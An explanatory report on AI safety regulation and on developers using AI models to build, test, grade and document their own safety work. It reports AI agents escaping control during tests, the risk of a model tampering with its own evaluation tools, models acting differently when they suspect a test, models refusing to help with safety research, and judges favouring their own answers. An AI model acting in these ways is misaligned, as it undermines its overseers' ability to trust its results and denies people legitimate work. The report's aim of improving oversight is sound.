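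Nora's five-person start-up falls below the thresholds for the heaviest duties under SB 53 and RAISE, and it doesn't train the kind of model the EU code covers. If she sold her dosage model in Europe, it might count as a high-risk medical device, in which case an outside body might have to assess it. Otherwise, the strictest requirement might come from a hospital that insisted on ISO certification. Nora would then need someone else, perhaps Omar or a consultant, to audit her work.

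### Enforcement so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July was an early test of the law. The state said the incident didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The EU code is broader and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

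California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the incident anyway and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

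The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop those violations. A court could therefore change how OpenAI oversees its tests. But the case isn't evidence that SB 53's governance rules work, because the reported claims don't rely on them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law offers no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favourable, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The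 pace of change is a good reason not to write today's tests into law, but a weaker reason to leave out rules on roles, since a ban on approving one's own work wouldn't go out of date with the next model.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed study of how to implement SB 53. It describes the law as letting companies design their own risk management while giving public bodies ways to verify what they disclose. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers works at Transluce, and another has since joined Anthropic. New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to SB 53.

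According to the study, the level of detail in companies' frameworks is one of the choices California makes early in implementation. The state could ask each company to name the person who approves launches, the person who signs the risk report and the manager who sets the testers' pay. Vera's company would then have to name her for all three roles.

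## AI systems that build, test and document

Vera's company could split her roles among three people and still have one AI model do most of the work for all three. Suppose Dana uses a model to write the weapons filter, Ravi uses it to write dangerous requests and grade the filter's responses, and Lena uses it to draft the system card. If the model doesn't recognise that a question about mixing farm chemicals could be a request for a poison, the filter will let the question through, and Ravi's test probably won't include one like it. If the test does include one, the model may grade the reply as harmless and then write in Lena's draft that the filter worked. Human reviewers can also miss the same things as each other, but two colleagues presumably differ more than two copies of one model.

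### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 admits that staff, under time pressure, used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. Three teams tested for dangerous abilities, a fourth criticised their report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. Despite these separate roles, they relied at least partly on software that the model had helped to repair.

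Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could tamper with the tools meant to measure it. It considered the risk small because its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since Anthropic looked for those goals partly with the same tools, although outside bodies such as Apollo Research also examined the model. Anthropic also warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, which can spoil a test even if the model is not misaligned.

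In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with such research, which is at least easy to notice. For models like these, shared mistakes look like a more immediate problem than sabotage, though the result may not hold for more capable models.

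Models have since appeared in more of the roles. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 as a grader and transcript reviewer when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of the model's history. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic (2026) removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to the new model. The mistake was small, but it shows why a developer needs a record of which model produced which text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August includes about two pages of Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment.

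The newest Claude system card, from November, covers Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge, which cheema takes to be another model, scored it from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or higher, meaning the suspicion appeared to shape a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed. Readers deciding how far to trust the tests therefore depend on another automated score.

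*GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), a post on the blog of the software firm Vellum, reports that earlier OpenAI models supervised Astra's training. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic, describes AI agents that invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The methods worked on public benchmarks, but Anthropic cautions that automated evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment. An agent that builds a safeguard to raise a benchmark score may leave problems the benchmark doesn't measure, since fixing them wouldn't raise the score.

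Developers have good reason to use models this way. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 covered thousands of transcripts, far more than a few people could read before a launch. But events outside the graded results can still change a company's risk assessment. By the time it released Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

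### Models that favour their own answers

A judge model may give its own answers high scores because they are better. To check for bias, researchers therefore compare the score a model gives its own answer with the scores other models give the same answer.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had AI models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges ranked it. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Seeing which model had written each answer accounted for only about 8% of the bias, so removing the names would do little to fix it. Earlier research summarised in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) links self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. This may explain the bias, because a model's own phrasing stays predictable to it with the name removed.

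The evidence on related models is more mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text. All of them favoured their own outputs, and in nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family, the judge also favoured the related model's outputs. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had large models judge smaller ones. The larger Gemma model gave its smaller relative a win rate 3.8 percentage points higher than the other judges did. The difference was 2.6 points for LLaMA, but Qwen's larger model rated its relative 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

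Two other studies found little or no sign that judges favor models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests models on risks to children, found no strong tendency for judges to score their own family more leniently. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared three models' answers to the same questions and used human scores to control for real differences in quality. The remaining family preferences were all under 0.04 standard deviations and consistent with chance.

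A developer therefore can't know whether its judge is biased without measuring the bias on the task at hand. Even a small bias can change the result when a model is near a threshold. If a model must answer 95% of questions safely and answers only 93% safely, a judge that overestimates that share by three points will pass it.

### How well models judge safety research

Someone also has to decide which tests are worth building, and a model may be worse at this than at grading answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

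Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other. Other researchers preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested in August, chose it 60% of the time, and almost all the other models were close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

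Some of the mistakes had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite being instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points.

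The comparison somewhat overstates human performance, because the benchmark keeps only cases in which a human expert was sure. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A company that replaced its judge model with one tired researcher might gain very little. Two researchers who had to talk through and resolve their disagreements would probably do better.

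A judge's instructions can matter more than its model family. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had models separate sound research proposals from unsound ones and compared their answers with experts' judgements. With a standard prompt, the older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B accepted all the sound proposals but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. If Dana writes the instructions for the model that grades her filter, she is in effect deciding how strict the grading is.

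### Teams of AI agents

A developer could try to separate the roles inside the AI system by making one copy of a model the coder, another the reviewer and a third the manager. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of this kind, using five Claude models. Every agent in a team ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them to reach 95%, for an average cost of $1,445, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss. In a second task, they built a program to recommend news articles,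 and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

The basic team had a project manager, who divided up the work, and eight coders, who couldn't message one another. On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the same model working alone. On the news task, Mythos Preview's gap was only three points, the smallest of any model, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

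The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, averaged across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points | +12 points |
| Team with a group chat | +13 (may be chance) | +4 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 | +2 (may be chance) |
| Team with a safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Team with both lead and document | +32 | +9 |

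Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage from 24 points to four, so they explain 84% of the gap. On the news task, where agents rarely noticed the harm at all, the same behaviours explain only 16% of the gap, which may be due to chance.

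The safety lead was one of the eight coders. It was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file, so it had a reason to run the finished program and could repair faults in other coders' parts. The group chat let agents mention faults but made nobody responsible for fixing them. The chat closed most of the sepsis gap for Mythos Preview but none of it for Opus 4.6.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when they had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. This may be because each coder still worked mainly on one part, although reviewers could ask for changes. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't include the review arrangements in their statistical analysis, so this explanation is less certain. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also didn't close the gap on the sepsis task.

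The safety document, in which the manager wrote down what safety required before dividing up the work, had a different effect. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program but seems to have made them more cautious. That difference may explain why the lead and the document did best together. On the news task, though, the combination still did worse than a single agent.

These results support clear responsibility, with the power to act on it, more than separation from the builders. A team of copies of one model can have the drawbacks of separation, since each agent sees only part of the work, without gaining a second point of view. However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and one of the five, Sonnet 4.6, also judged from the transcripts whether agents had noticed or ignored a fault. Any bias this caused is less likely to have affected the sepsis scores, which came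 from counting missed patients.

### Bringing in other models and people

A developer can use another company's model as the judge, which reduces the risk of self-preference and should catch some mistakes that models in one family share. Judges from different companies can disagree. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) had judges decide whether answers contained a refusal or a warning. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77% of the answers; the researchers had predicted at least 85%.

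People can use disagreements between judges to decide which answers to check. If two such judges grade 1,000 answers for Ravi and disagree on 230, he can read those 230 in under eight hours at two minutes each. He should also read some of the other 770, because models from different companies can make the same mistake. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* argues in its subtitle that consensus among models "is not human alignment".

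If 3% of the agreed grades are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one grade is wrong, the chance is 13%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch common mistakes but can easily miss a rare one, including one that a model made deliberately. Ravi should also draw the sample from the raw logs, since a model that prepared the list could leave things out.

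When a person is assigned to check an AI system's work, that person has to do the checking without AI. A company that pays people per answer should expect some of them to use a chatbot. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, each annotator confirmed that they had used no AI. The researchers had discarded an earlier file of labels because it was an exact copy of another.

Dana's company may not want to use an outside judge if that means sending an unreleased model's answers to a competitor, especially answers about weapons. It could run an open model on its own computers instead, but a weaker judge may miss more than a biased one. Ravi could compare the candidate judges on 200 answers that people have already graded. He should write and finalize the judge's instructions before he sees any results.

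A named person can also sign for the result. Naming a responsible agent helped the AI teams on the sepsis task because the agent could examine the whole program and change it. A manager who signs a report on code she can't read, after a model has assured her that it works, can do neither. She needs the raw results, time to question them and the authority to delay the launch.

The order of writing also matters. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Ravi could do the same with an AI writing tool. He would write his main conclusions from the results before reading the model's draft, then approve what Lena publishes. The system card could list, next to his name, which models wrote the tests, which graded the answers, and how many answers a person read.
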